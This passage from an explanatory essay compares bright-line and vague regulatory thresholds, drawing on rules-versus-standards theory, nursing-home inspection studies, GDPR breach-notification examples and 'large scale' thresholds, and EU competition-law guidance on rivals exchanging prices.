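# Worked hypotheticals and bright lines as ways to define who a regulation covers

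## Two ways to say where a law begins to apply

A regulatory threshold is the point at which a law's duties start to bind a firm, a product or an activity. Laws on data protection, mergers, hazardous materials and artificial intelligence often don't cover small or harmless cases, so their drafters have to say which cases those are. Some drafters use a vague threshold, which is a term with no exact boundary, such as "large scale" or "high risk". Others use a bright line, which is a number or a simple fact that anyone can check without exercising judgment. A regulator that administers a vague threshold can publish worked hypotheticals, which are invented cases that it decides, with reasons, to show how the words apply. These mostly appear in guidance, the regulator's published reading of a law, which usually does not bind courts.

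Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule states in advance what people must do ("drive no faster than 110"). A standard states an aim ("drive safely") and leaves someone to decide later what it required. Many writers use "principle" to mean much the same as "standard".

### One trigger, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants the operators of lithium battery warehouses to get a fire plan approved, but only where a fire would endanger people. It could write the trigger in any of these ways:

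- The law covers any warehouse holding "a dangerous quantity" of lithium batteries.
- The law covers any warehouse holding more than 10 tonnes of lithium batteries.
- The law covers "a dangerous quantity", and the regulator adds three decided cases. Six tonnes on open racks beside a primary school are in scope, because fire would run through the stock before the children could get away. Fourteen tonnes in separate concrete bays, two kilometres from the nearest house, are out, because a fire would stay in one bay and reach nobody. Three tonnes of damaged batteries on a busy industrial estate are in, because damaged cells can ignite on their own.

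Under the first version, an operator with 9.8 tonnes can hire a fire engineer and a lawyer and still not learn until the inspection whether the regulator agrees with them. Under the second, it can settle the matter by weighing what it has, provided the law also says what to weigh, including whether packaging and returned units waiting for collection count. Under the third, the operator looks for the decided case that most resembles its own warehouse. If the resemblance is close, it has a fairly firm answer. If not, it has to rely on the engineer and the lawyer again.

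Tonnage in the second version is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what lawmakers care about. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains the idea with a motorway speed limit. Lawmakers want safety, but they set a specific speed because "all drivers must drive safely" would only restate the aim. A proxy produces errors in two directions. The 10-tonne line is over-inclusive because it covers the remote warehouse with the concrete bays, where the law's purpose does not require a fire plan. It is also under-inclusive because it misses the racks beside the school and the heap of damaged cells.

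Legislators can keep a numerical threshold but make it less rigid. Under a rebuttable presumption, an operator that crosses 10 tonnes is in scope unless it proves that it should be out, so the remote warehouse can try to show that it should be excluded. This corrects only over-inclusion, and it brings back some of the argument about danger that the threshold was meant to avoid. Under a safe harbour, the regulator treats a firm as compliant or out of scope if it meets a stated condition, such as holding less than one tonne of undamaged batteries.

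In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the total computation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable of them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. American frontier AI laws use 10^26. Like tonnage, compute can be under-inclusive. A developer can give a smaller model much of a larger one's ability at lower cost through distillation, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

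### Who pays for the deciding, and when

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as an economic one. A lawmaker who writes a rule works out in advance what the law should require in a given situation, through research, hearings and drafting. A lawmaker who writes a standard puts that work off, so every firm has to pay for advice and every inspector or judge has to make a fresh inquiry. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, and the choice depends on how often the same situation recurs.

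Suppose the fire tests and hearings behind the 10-tonne line cost $1,000,000, and each operator then spends $1,000 on weighing its stock. Enacting the phrase "a dangerous quantity" instead would cost only $100,000, but each application of it would cost $10,000 for engineers, lawyers and inspectors.

| | Rule: over 10 tonnes | Standard: "a dangerous quantity" |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
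| Each application | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total for 5,000 applications | $6,000,000 | $50,100,000 |
| Total for 10 applications | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |

The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $9,000 at each use, so it breaks even at 100 uses. With 5,000 warehouses, the rule is much cheaper overall. With ten, the legislature would spend a million dollars to settle a question that the operators could have settled one at a time for a fifth of that. The comparison depends on how often somebody has to answer the question, so a rule can still be cheaper for a law that covers five companies if each of them must answer it for every product.

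Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a published rule than a standard whose content is decided after they have acted, because the rule is easier to look up.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. The battery rule could set the threshold at 10 tonnes, or 5 within 200 metres of a school, or 1 if the batteries are damaged. It would still be a rule, because its content would be fixed in advance, but it would miss fewer dangerous warehouses. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity, and a lawmaker can reduce some of it by adding detail. Worked hypotheticals fit between Kaplow's two options of deciding the content in advance and deciding it later. The regulator decides a few situations in advance and leaves the rest for later, which saves effort if it picks the situations that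 recur most.

Kaplow's analysis assumed that the regulator can find out what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital if this is cheap for them and less if it is expensive, but only the banks know which it is. Under a standard such as "banks must take due care", the banks move first and the regulator learns from what they do. This can work well with many small banks, although some hold too much capital and waste money while others hold too little and pay to adjust. But a single large bank can deliberately hold little capital, knowing that the regulator will hesitate to order a costly adjustment afterwards. A rule announced beforehand prevents this. The concern applies wherever a few very large firms make up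 most of an industry, as in frontier AI. However, the model assumes that rules are perfectly enforced, so it leaves out attempts to get around the number a rule sets.

### When more rules give less certainty

Attempts to evade a rule matter a good deal in practice. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, discussed the schemes people use to get around simple legal commands. John Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, argued that the obvious remedy, adding rules to close each gap, can be self-defeating. Precise rules give more certainty when conduct is simple and stable, but principles can give more in complex, changing fields with strong economic interests. In tax law, for example, well-advised firms look for a gap between two rules, the legislature fills it with a third rule that has gaps of its own, and eventually few people can say with confidence how the whole set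 applies to a new transaction.

Part of the evidence comes from Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), *The Politics of Legalism*, which compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. Australia had adopted 31 national standards in 1987, such as providing a homelike environment and respecting residents' dignity. They were so broad that critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors were checking over a thousand once state rules were included. John and Valerie Braithwaite were rather embarrassed by the Australian standards when they began the project, and expected no two inspectors to interpret them the same way.

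To test this, they drew a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, one of which refused to take part. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team of two or three, but the nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability coefficient for the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency, and rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. On the homelike environment standard, their initial ratings matched in 88 percent of homes.

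For the United States the authors relied on earlier studies of how far two teams cited the same violations:

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap in violations cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project, state and federal teams | 20 | about a month | 8 percent |
| Tennessee, two state teams | 21 | one day | 25 percent of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts, state and independent teams | 13 | none | 58 percent |

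The American and Australian figures measure different things. Suppose two teams judge 100 standards and each finds 10 violations, 5 of them in common. The teams agree on only a third of the 15 violations cited, but they gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 standards. Overlap in violations is nearly always lower than overall agreement. The time between inspections is also a problem. NARA's *Interrater Reliability*, a paper from an American association of regulators, warns against judging consistency by a second inspection soon after the first, because such inspections do not produce reliable results.

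Braithwaite and Braithwaite had partial answers. The Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes, so a large number of easy passes does not explain their score. In the Wisconsin project, an internal federal memorandum concluded that most of what the second team found had been there for the first team to see. But the Australian figures cover only consistency within a state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. The study is good evidence that inspectors can apply broad standards consistently, but weaker evidence about how much better they do than inspectors with precise rules. Harkins, drawing on studies back to the 1990s, reports that American inspections still do not accurately determine whether a home complies.

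The fieldwork, which covered 103 inspections across the two countries, is more persuasive about why the long list failed. American inspectors could not remember hundreds of standards. They forgot some, formed a general impression of what was wrong, and then searched the list for something to cite. Because several standards often fitted the same fault, a longer list gave them more discretion. Australian teams had few enough standards to review the evidence on each one.

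The long list also suited managers who wanted to look compliant. If inspectors counted ticks for attendance at activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents. The administrators' attitude was "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Inspectors also quietly bent rules that made no sense in a particular case. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations forbade. Neither could use the toilet, and a move would have upset both. The inspector let it pass and warned the managers that a colleague might not. The rule was precise, but because it was over-inclusive, managers could not predict whether it would be enforced.

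One Australian result comes closer to the position of a firm trying to work out where it stands. The researchers asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes soon after an inspection, and on average their ratings matched the inspection team's 92 percent of the time. Some directors may have picked up the team's views during the visit. The standards were vaguely worded, but the people using them had talked at length about what they meant, and 93 percent of directors in the country had taken a course on them. The researchers credit that shared training for much of the agreement.

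Braithwaite's argument applies only partly to the question of who a law covers. The inspectors were judging compliance with duties, and every home already knew that the law applied to it. The American trouble also came from the number of rules, and a single numerical threshold avoids that problem until drafters start to add exceptions and counting rules. The argument is therefore much stronger against the long list of refinements that a bright line tends to attract than against the line itself.

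Broad principles do not produce certainty on their own. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Julia Black (2008) examined the move towards principles at the Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's financial regulator. Principles are meant to let firms find their own way to comply, but Black argues that firms may act cautiously and give up this flexibility if they cannot tell what enforcers will accept. She also argues that the approach works only where the regulator and firms already trust each other. Black prefers a tiered system, with detailed rules beneath the principles in some areas and principles behind the rules to stop firms from exploiting gaps.

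### How an example reaches cases it does not mention

Regulations can also use examples to supply the detail beneath a principle. In *Regulating by Example*, Susan Morse and Leigh Osofsky (2018) write that American agency regulations are full of examples, that firms and their advisers study them closely, and that courts disagree about whether they are an independent source of law. Morse and Osofsky argue that they are, and that by default an example ranks equally with the rest of the regulation. A court therefore should not treat it as a mere illustration, to be set aside whenever the general wording seems to conflict with it. They reason that concrete cases help an agency communicate more clearly and that people already treat the examples as law.

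This argument concerns examples printed inside binding regulations. An example in guidance lacks that authority because the text around it usually does not bind courts either. The same method of reading still applies to examples in guidance. Morse and Osofsky hold that readers should extend examples to new facts by analogy, as common-law judges do with earlier decisions, while checking the result against the wider regulation and statute.

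Suppose an operator keeps 7 tonnes of new batteries on open racks next to a care home. No decided case mentions care homes. The operator's lawyer could reason like this:

1. The nearest decided case is the school. The stock and the racks are similar, and in both places the neighbours are vulnerable.
2. The differences are one more tonne of batteries, and elderly residents in place of pupils.
3. The regulator's reason was that fire would spread before the neighbours could get away. An extra tonne does nothing to slow the fire, and care home residents will probably leave more slowly than children.
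4. The case that went the other way turned on concrete bays and distance. This warehouse has neither.
5. The law is meant to protect people from fire, and covering the warehouse serves that aim. It is in scope.

The third step matters most, and it depends on the regulator having given a reason. If the regulator had given only a verdict, the lawyer could not tell whether the school mattered because children are slow to evacuate or because the legislature wanted special protection for schools.

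Even when examples come with reasons, some cases remain unclear. If the same batteries were kept in concrete bays but still beside the care home, the warehouse would have the same bays as the excluded example and the same neighbours as the covered one. The remote warehouse had both bays and distance, so nobody can tell whether bays alone would have been enough to exclude it. A pair of examples that differed in only one fact would have settled this. Analogy also fails when a case involves a new kind of fact, such as a battery with a different chemistry that burns in another way.

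Courts have the same problem with real cases. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), the Supreme Court of California allowed a mother who had seen a car kill her daughter to claim for emotional injury. It held that such claims depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. As Stevens (2020) recounts in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, the court said that no fixed rule could determine when an injury was reasonably foreseeable. Later courts had a decided case and a vague phrase to work from, but no precise line showing which claims qualified.

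### Gaming, legal certainty and adaptability

The first question about either form of threshold is whether firms game it. Gaming means arranging conduct to land on the preferred side of a threshold without changing what the law is meant to regulate, as when an operator splits 12 tonnes between two adjoining sheds to stay under a 10-tonne threshold. It can cause bunching, an unusual cluster of cases just on the favourable side of a number. A register with forty warehouses at 9.9 tonnes and two at 10.1 would deserve a closer look.

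Another criterion is legal certainty, or how well those subject to the law can tell in advance whether and how it applies to them. A numerical threshold usually provides this certainty, but a firm may have trouble measuring where it stands even when the threshold itself is easy to understand.

The remaining question is adaptability, meaning how well a threshold keeps catching the intended cases as technology and markets change, and how fast somebody can revise it. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observes that statutes can use strict wording because Parliament has the authority to change them when circumstances change. The strength of that defence of the bright line depends on how quickly the legislature acts. If manufacturers double the energy stored in each kilogram of battery, the 10-tonne line will exempt warehouses holding twice as much energy as before, until someone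 amends it.

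## Data protection: reportable breaches and "large scale" processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that handles information about people, but some of its duties begin only above a threshold, and legislators defined most of those thresholds in words rather than numbers. To clarify which data breaches must be reported, regulators published worked hypotheticals with reasons. For "large scale" processing, they gave a short list of examples, and some national authorities later supplied numbers.

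### Three outcomes for a data breach

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or exposure of personal data. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must keep a record of every breach. It must also notify the national data protection authority, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If a high risk is likely, the controller must also tell the people affected.

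A breach can therefore require only a private record, a report to the authority, or both a report to the authority and a message to everyone affected. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for either level of risk, but it does set a time limit for reporting. Where feasible, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

The EU's data protection authorities published general guidance on breaches in 2017, before the law applied, and later accepted that it lacked practical detail. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, then drew on the notifications they had received to invent eighteen typical breaches for its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021). For each one, the Board sets out the facts, assesses the risk and marks which steps the controller must take.

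Two of the cases concern attackers who deceive people to get at data. The other sixteen cover ransomware, hacking, staff misconduct and mistakes, stolen devices and papers, and misdirected messages. In six of these sixteen the controller only has to keep a record. In seven it has to tell both the authority and the people affected. In the other three it has to tell the authority but not the people affected.

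### Ransomware with and without a backup

Ransomware is malicious code that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In the Board's first three cases, investigators found no sign that the attacker had copied any data out.

| | Case 1: small manufacturer | Case 2: agricultural company | Case 3: hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | a few dozen | a few dozen | thousands |
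| Files already encrypted by the victim | yes | no | not stated |
| Electronic backup | yes | no | yes |
| Time to restore the data | a few hours | five working days | two working days |
| Effect on people | none of note | minor delays to orders | cancelled or postponed surgery |
| Result | record only | notify authority | notify authority and tell patients |

The manufacturer and the agricultural company are the two most similar cases. Both held data on clients and employees, used outside security experts, and logged all data leaving their systems. The manufacturer restored its files from a backup within hours, but the agricultural company had to rebuild most of its records from paper, and some customers got their orders late.

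The Board requires the agricultural company to notify because the company had no electronic backup, restoring the data took time, deliveries could suffer, and details such as time stamps might be permanently lost. The last three reasons follow from the first, so the missing backup is the main fact that changes the result.

The Board's examples also differ in that the manufacturer had encrypted its files before the attack and the agricultural company had not. Encryption guards against a different harm, someone reading copied data. The Board warns that sophisticated malware can edit logs to remove its traces, so a clean log does not prove that nobody copied the data. If someone had secretly copied the files, the manufacturer's would have been unreadable, but the data of the agricultural company's clients would have been readable.

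Suppose another company has a good backup but no encryption, restores everything in three hours, and finds nothing suspicious in its logs. Its lawyer would argue by analogy to the quick recovery in Case 1, and the authority could answer with the warning about edited logs in Case 2. Neither case settles whether the breach must be reported, because the Board changed both the backup and the encryption between them.

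The hospital case shows that a breach can be high risk even when there is a backup. The hospital had one and recovered in less than half the time the agricultural company took. The Board still found a high risk because the hospital cancelled or postponed operations in the meantime. The hospital had to contact patients due for treatment during the outage and inform the others through a public announcement.

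The Board's answer in Case 2 is also equivocal. It presents the breach as posing a risk but not a high risk, yet says someone could argue for high risk because late payments or deliveries may cost people money. A company with slightly longer delays would know from this case that it had to notify the authority, but not whether it also had to tell its customers.

### Stolen devices and misdirected letters

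In Case 10, thieves take two tablets from a children's day-care centre. The tablets hold the children's names, birth dates and educational records, but they are encrypted, switched off and protected by a strong password. The centre has a backup and sends a command to wipe the tablets. The centre only has to record the breach. In Case 11, a thief takes a service company's notebook computer, which has no password and holds the names, addresses and birth dates of more than 100,000 customers. The company must notify the authority and tell the customers.

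These cases differ in both the number of people affected and the protection of the data, but the Board adds that encryption and a strong password could have kept the notebook theft from creating a risk. A lawyer can infer from this remark, much as from another example, that the theft of a properly encrypted device need not be reportable even if the device holds a large number of names.

The cases on misdirected messages are harder to predict:

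- In Case 13, a shop sends two customers each other's shoes, along with bills showing names, addresses and purchases. The shop does not have to notify the authority.
- In Case 15, the organiser of a language course emails a list of 15 participants to the wrong people. The list reveals that two of them are lactose intolerant, which is health data, a category that the GDPR protects specially. The organiser does not have to notify either.
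- In Case 16, a machine puts two letters in one envelope, and a car insurer's customer reads another customer's birth date, registration number and insurance rates. The insurer must notify the authority.

The Board found the single insurance letter reportable and the health data breach not, the reverse of what someone might have guessed from the law's headings. Its reasons explain the results reasonably well. Nobody is likely to suffer from a stranger knowing about their lactose intolerance, which, unlike some food preferences, does not hint at a religion. The insurance letter contained details that are not public, and the Board could not rule out that the recipient would post it online. But the GDPR's test is whether a risk is unlikely, and the Board rated the chance of misuse as low to medium. A cautious insurer could conclude that it must report almost any misdirected letter that includes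 a birth date.

Readers can also infer the wrong rule from the results. A law firm wrote on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, that every case in which the Board required a message to the people affected also mentioned a risk of identity theft. That is true of the notebook case, but not of the hospital case, where the danger was delayed treatment, or of Case 12, where someone steals a paper log book from a drug rehabilitation centre and the Board is concerned about patients' medical secrecy. A controller that used identity theft as its test would not have notified the people affected in either of those two cases.

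### Applying the cases to a real breach

In an invented case, the facts are known. In Case 1, the investigators know "with certainty" that nobody took any data. A real company on the second day of an attack often doesn't know what the attacker saw, and it may not know what was on a stolen computer. The EDPB tells controllers to judge the risk without waiting for a detailed forensic examination, and to assume the worse scenario if they are unsure about the attacker's access. They can notify first and send the details later. Many companies that turn out to resemble the manufacturer in Case 1 will therefore have good reason to notify before they know that they do.

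The 72-hour limit is also an imperfect bright line, since the Board remarks that a controller that meets it in a high-risk case may still have been too slow. The Board cautions that any change in the circumstances of a case may change the level of risk. This warning is probably unavoidable, but it limits how far a controller can treat a favourable example as a safe harbour.

A company can't game this rule by staying just under a number, but it makes the first assessment itself and could describe a breach as milder than it was. The GDPR's compulsory record, which the authority can inspect, guards against this, and the Board warns of sanctions if a controller dismisses a risk that then materialises. Companies can also prepare for a favourable result by encrypting files and keeping backups. The JD Supra commentary advises this, noting that robust backups can save a company from having to notify.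 Such preparation is not gaming, because it reduces the harm itself. This is an advantage of explaining examples in terms of harm, because the easiest way for a firm to resemble the favourable case is often to become safer.

The cases have also aged fairly well, partly because the Board described technology in general terms. The manufacturer used "state-of-the-art" encryption, which means different things as technology improves. That wording helps the example stay current but adds another vague term to it. The Board admits that progress in codebreaking could one day make such files readable, which would make a harmless theft harmful years later.

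### The same guidance, very different numbers

If the guidance gave controllers everywhere a clear and common answer, one might expect similar countries to report breaches at similar rates. They don't. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) collected notifications from the authorities of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the United Kingdom. These are some of its figures for the year to 27 January 2026:

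| Country | Notifications | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Spain | 3,033 | 6.4 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Greece | 288 | 2.8 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

Dutch organisations reported about 160 times as many breaches per head as Romanian ones. Part of that gap could reflect how much of each economy runs on computers. The Dutch rate is also 22 times the Belgian one, which is harder to explain that way because the two neighbours are similarly rich and digitised.

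The data are rough. Several authorities, including those in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Italy, had not published full figures for 2025, so DLA Piper extrapolated from part of the year. Some countries also changed how they record notifications. Bulgaria's total rose from 38 to 382 in one year, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in the number of breaches. But measurement errors are unlikely to explain all of the difference between countries, which also appears in the totals since 2018. Over that period the Netherlands had 210,913 notifications, while Romania, with a similar population, had 1,769.

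There is also little sign that the guidelines made countries' reporting rates more similar. Per head, Germany reported about ten times as many breaches as Italy in the latest year, and about eleven times as many over the whole period since 2018. The gap between the Netherlands and Romania was wider in the latest year than over the whole period. This is a crude test, because the totals include four years in which controllers already had the final cases, but a large effect would probably still have shown up.

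Factors other than the wording of the threshold could explain the spread. The Netherlands had its own breach-reporting law from 2016, so its organisations had practice before the GDPR applied. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies, which generally report cross-border breaches to the Irish authority even when most of the people affected live elsewhere. An organisation that doesn't notice a breach, or doesn't know it has a duty to report, won't report it however clear the examples are.

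Enforcement culture is an obvious possible explanation for the differences in reporting rates, but fines are a poor measure of it. By DLA Piper's count, fines in Italy since 2018 total €277 million, yet Italy has one of the lowest reporting rates. Denmark has one of the highest, with fines totaling less than €1 million, and its authority can't impose fines but must recommend them to the courts. These totals depend heavily on a few cases against very large companies, so they are weak evidence of what a dentist expects to happen after reporting a lost laptop or keeping quiet about it. A helpful authority with a simple online form might raise the reporting rate more than a severe one.

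The statistics therefore show that controllers behave differently despite having the same guidance, but not that they read it differently. To test that, researchers would need to ask privacy officers in several countries about the same breach and compare their answers, much as John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspectors' ratings.

### Over-reporting and the plan to raise the threshold

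DLA Piper writes that authorities have been "inundated" with notifications. Across the countries with data, the daily average rose 22 percent in the latest year, from 363 to 443. The firm is unsure why. It suggests possible causes including more cyberattacks, media attention, and newer EU laws with their own reporting duties, which may have made companies think about breaches more.

Controllers over-report when they notify breaches below the threshold, so a high number of notifications does not by itself show over-reporting. To measure it, an authority would have to publish the share of notifications that it considered unnecessary, and DLA Piper's survey contains no such figure. A cautious controller does have an incentive to over-report, because reporting a harmless breach takes a few hours, whereas staying silent about a harmful one may bring sanctions for the silence as well as for the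 breach. A controller with poor security might instead fear that a report will bring an investigation. Both kinds of controller may exist in every country, in different proportions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. In May 2026 a draft from the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, kept the higher threshold but went back to 72 hours. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which returns to 96 hours according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance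 but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks with the European Parliament would start once Parliament had settled its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing threshold and the 72-hour deadline remain in force.

The higher threshold would change the outcome in only three of the sixteen Board cases discussed above: the agricultural company, the insurer's stray letter, and Case 8, in which a departing employee copies clients' contact details to win them for a new business. Controllers would no longer have to notify the authority of these breaches but would still have to record them. Nothing would change for the six breaches that need only a record or the seven high-risk ones. How many real notifications would disappear depends on how many real breaches resemble the three, which can't be determined from invented cases.

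Controllers would find it simpler to judge one level of risk instead of two, but a mistake about high risk would matter more. Under the present law, if the agricultural company wrongly decides that the risk is not high, the authority still receives a report and can correct the decision. Under the proposal, the same mistake would mean that nobody outside the company hears of the attack. The Board's remark that one could argue for high risk in this case would then affect whether the company reports at all.

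Under the Council's May draft, the Board would have to publish two lists, one of circumstances in which a breach is likely to result in a high risk and one of circumstances in which it is not. The EU AI Act calls for a similar pair of lists for high-risk AI systems. The Board's lists would be due within nine months of the new rules applying, and the Board would have to review them at least every three years. Controllers would still have to assess each breach individually under the draft. The lists' usefulness will depend on whether the Board gives reasons. "Loss of an encrypted device" is easy to look up, but a controller whose only backup was on the same device would not know from a bare entry what to do.

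### What counts as "large scale"

The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the data protection regulator. Public bodies generally need one. A private organisation needs one if its core activities include large-scale processing of specially protected data, such as health records, or regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. Large-scale use of health data can also require an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, before the processing begins.

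The GDPR does not define "large scale". The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the Board, named factors to consider in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016): the number of people, the amount of data, the duration of the processing and its geographical extent. Its examples of large-scale processing include a hospital processing patient data in its ordinary business, a bank or insurer processing customer data, a city transport system tracking travel cards, and a search engine using personal data for targeted advertising. It also gave an individual physician's processing of patient records as an example of processing that is not large scale.

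These examples are much less informative than the breach cases because each is one line long and gives no reasons. They are also too far apart to help the organisations in the middle, which are the ones that need it. Hardly anyone would have confused a hospital with a single doctor. A clinic with nine doctors resembles a hospital in some respects and a single doctor's practice in others, and the examples give no way to tell which respects matter.

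Some national authorities filled the gap with numerical thresholds. The Estonian authority set the threshold for large-scale processing at 5,000 people or more for specially protected data such as health records, 10,000 or more for other higher-risk data such as financial information, and 50,000 or more for all other data. This resembles the more detailed kind of rule Kaplow had in mind.

Allen & Overy's *Dutch Data Protection Agency issues guidance on large-scale data processing in healthcare* describes the Dutch authority's rules, which cover only healthcare. Hospitals, pharmacies, out-of-hours medical centres and care groups always count as large scale. A general practice or specialist clinic counts if it keeps its patients' data in one information system and either has more than 10,000 registered patients or treats more than 10,000 a year on average.

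The two authorities thus read the same words in the same regulation and set thresholds that differ by a factor of two. Estonia's threshold of 5,000 people is stricter in absolute terms than the Dutch threshold of 10,000. But Estonia has less than a tenth of the Dutch population, so the Dutch threshold is stricter relative to population. The Working Party had allowed for both measures.

The GDPR lets member states require a data protection officer in further cases, and Germany did so with a staff threshold. Its Federal Data Protection Act first required an officer wherever at least 10 people were constantly engaged in the automated processing of personal data. In 2019 the legislature raised the number to 20 to relieve small firms and clubs. The count includes most employees who regularly use a computer for names and addresses, so a receptionist counts as much as a researcher. An organisation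 below the threshold could still need an officer under the German act if, for instance, it had to carry out an impact assessment.

The staff number is a loose proxy for what concerns the GDPR. It needlessly covers a joinery with 25 office workers who handle little besides orders and invoices. On its own, it would also miss a five-person company that analyses the health records of a million people, although the GDPR's general test would still cover that company.

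Two invented private clinics show how each approach applies to a medium-sized practice. Clinic A has 8,000 patients, and 24 of its staff work with patient data on computers. Clinic B has 12,000 patients and 15 such staff. Each keeps all its records in a single system.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| EU examples | no clear answer | no clear answer |
| Estonia: 5,000 people | large scale | large scale |
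| Netherlands: 10,000 patients | not large scale | large scale |
| Germany: 20 staff (from 2019) | needs an officer | staff rule does not apply, EU test still does |

The clinics can answer the Estonian and Dutch questions by checking their patient registers, and the German one by checking their staff lists. Under the EU examples, both clinics have to weigh the factors and perhaps pay for advice. A clinic in doubt can appoint a data protection officer anyway, just as it can report a breach to be safe, but it has to pay for the officer every year.

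The numbers differ, however, in how much legal certainty they give. Germany's was in a statute, so courts had to apply it. The Estonian and Dutch numbers are guidance. A Dutch clinic with 8,000 patients has good reason to think that its own authority will not demand an officer, but a court could read "large scale" differently. A clinic group with branches in both countries would have to follow two readings of one EU regulation. The staff rule also only partly answers Clinic B's question. After counting its 15 employees, the clinic must still compare itself with the hospital and the single doctor.

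Numerical thresholds also let organisations game the rules in ways that the examples did not. A Dutch clinic with 12,000 patients could split its records between two information systems and argue that neither holds more than 10,000. A German firm with 21 people working at computers could move two of them to a contractor. Neither step would make patients or customers safer. Bunching of clinics or firms just below the thresholds could help show whether organisations do this.

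The Council's May draft would reduce some of the national variation, but only for impact assessments. National authorities publish their own lists of the kinds of processing that require an assessment. Under the draft, the Board would replace these lists with a single EU list. It would also have to publish a list of processing that needs no assessment, which has been optional until now.

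## Competition law: worked examples for agreements between rivals

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to compete less, but it also has to let them share research costs, buy supplies together or set technical standards, because customers often gain from this. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an agreement unlawful if it restricts competition appreciably and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. This test is vague, yet an agreement that fails it is void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

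An authority or court applies the test in two steps. It first asks whether the agreement has the object or effect of restricting competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove their effects. For the rest, the authority has to show an actual or likely effect on competition, such as on price, output, quality or innovation. If the agreement does restrict competition, the second step is to consider whether it brings efficiency gains, whether the companies could not achieve those gains with a less restrictive agreement, whether consumers share in them, and whether enough competition remains. The companies can defend the agreement on these grounds.

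### From clearance to self-assessment

Before May 2004, companies could get an answer in advance by notifying the Commission of their agreement. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, recalled in its *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023) that the Commission used to issue formal exemption decisions in individual cases and less formal comfort letters. Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification, so companies now assess their own agreements and find out whether they were right only if an authority investigates or somebody sues. This change moved much of the work of applying the standard, which Kaplow counted as its main cost, from the Commission to the companies and their lawyers.

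Guidance then became the main source of advance certainty. The current version is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). Lawyers call them the Horizontal Guidelines because they deal with companies at the same level of a market. They have eight chapters on types of cooperation, from joint research to sustainability, and each ends with examples. The Commission names legal certainty as an aim, but warns companies not to apply the Guidelines mechanically as a "checklist". It adds in a footnote that it may treat an agreement as harmful by nature even if it has not done so with a similar one before.

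### When a rival sends its prices

Suppose a ferry company, A, emails its only rival, B, the fares it plans to charge next summer. B did not ask for them and does not reply. The companies have made no agreement, and each continues to set its own fares.

Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation and then act on it in the market. B's silence would make that hard to prove, so authorities can presume that B, if it stays in the market, took A's fares into account when setting its own. A is liable for sending the fares, and B is liable too unless it publicly distances itself from the email or reports it to the authorities.

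This is one of four situations in a table that closes the Commission's chapter on information exchange:

| How the information travels | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B tell each other | liable | liable |
| A tells B | liable | liable under the presumption |
| A publishes it and B reads it | liable if publication amounts to a concerted practice | possibly liable if it requested or accepted the information |
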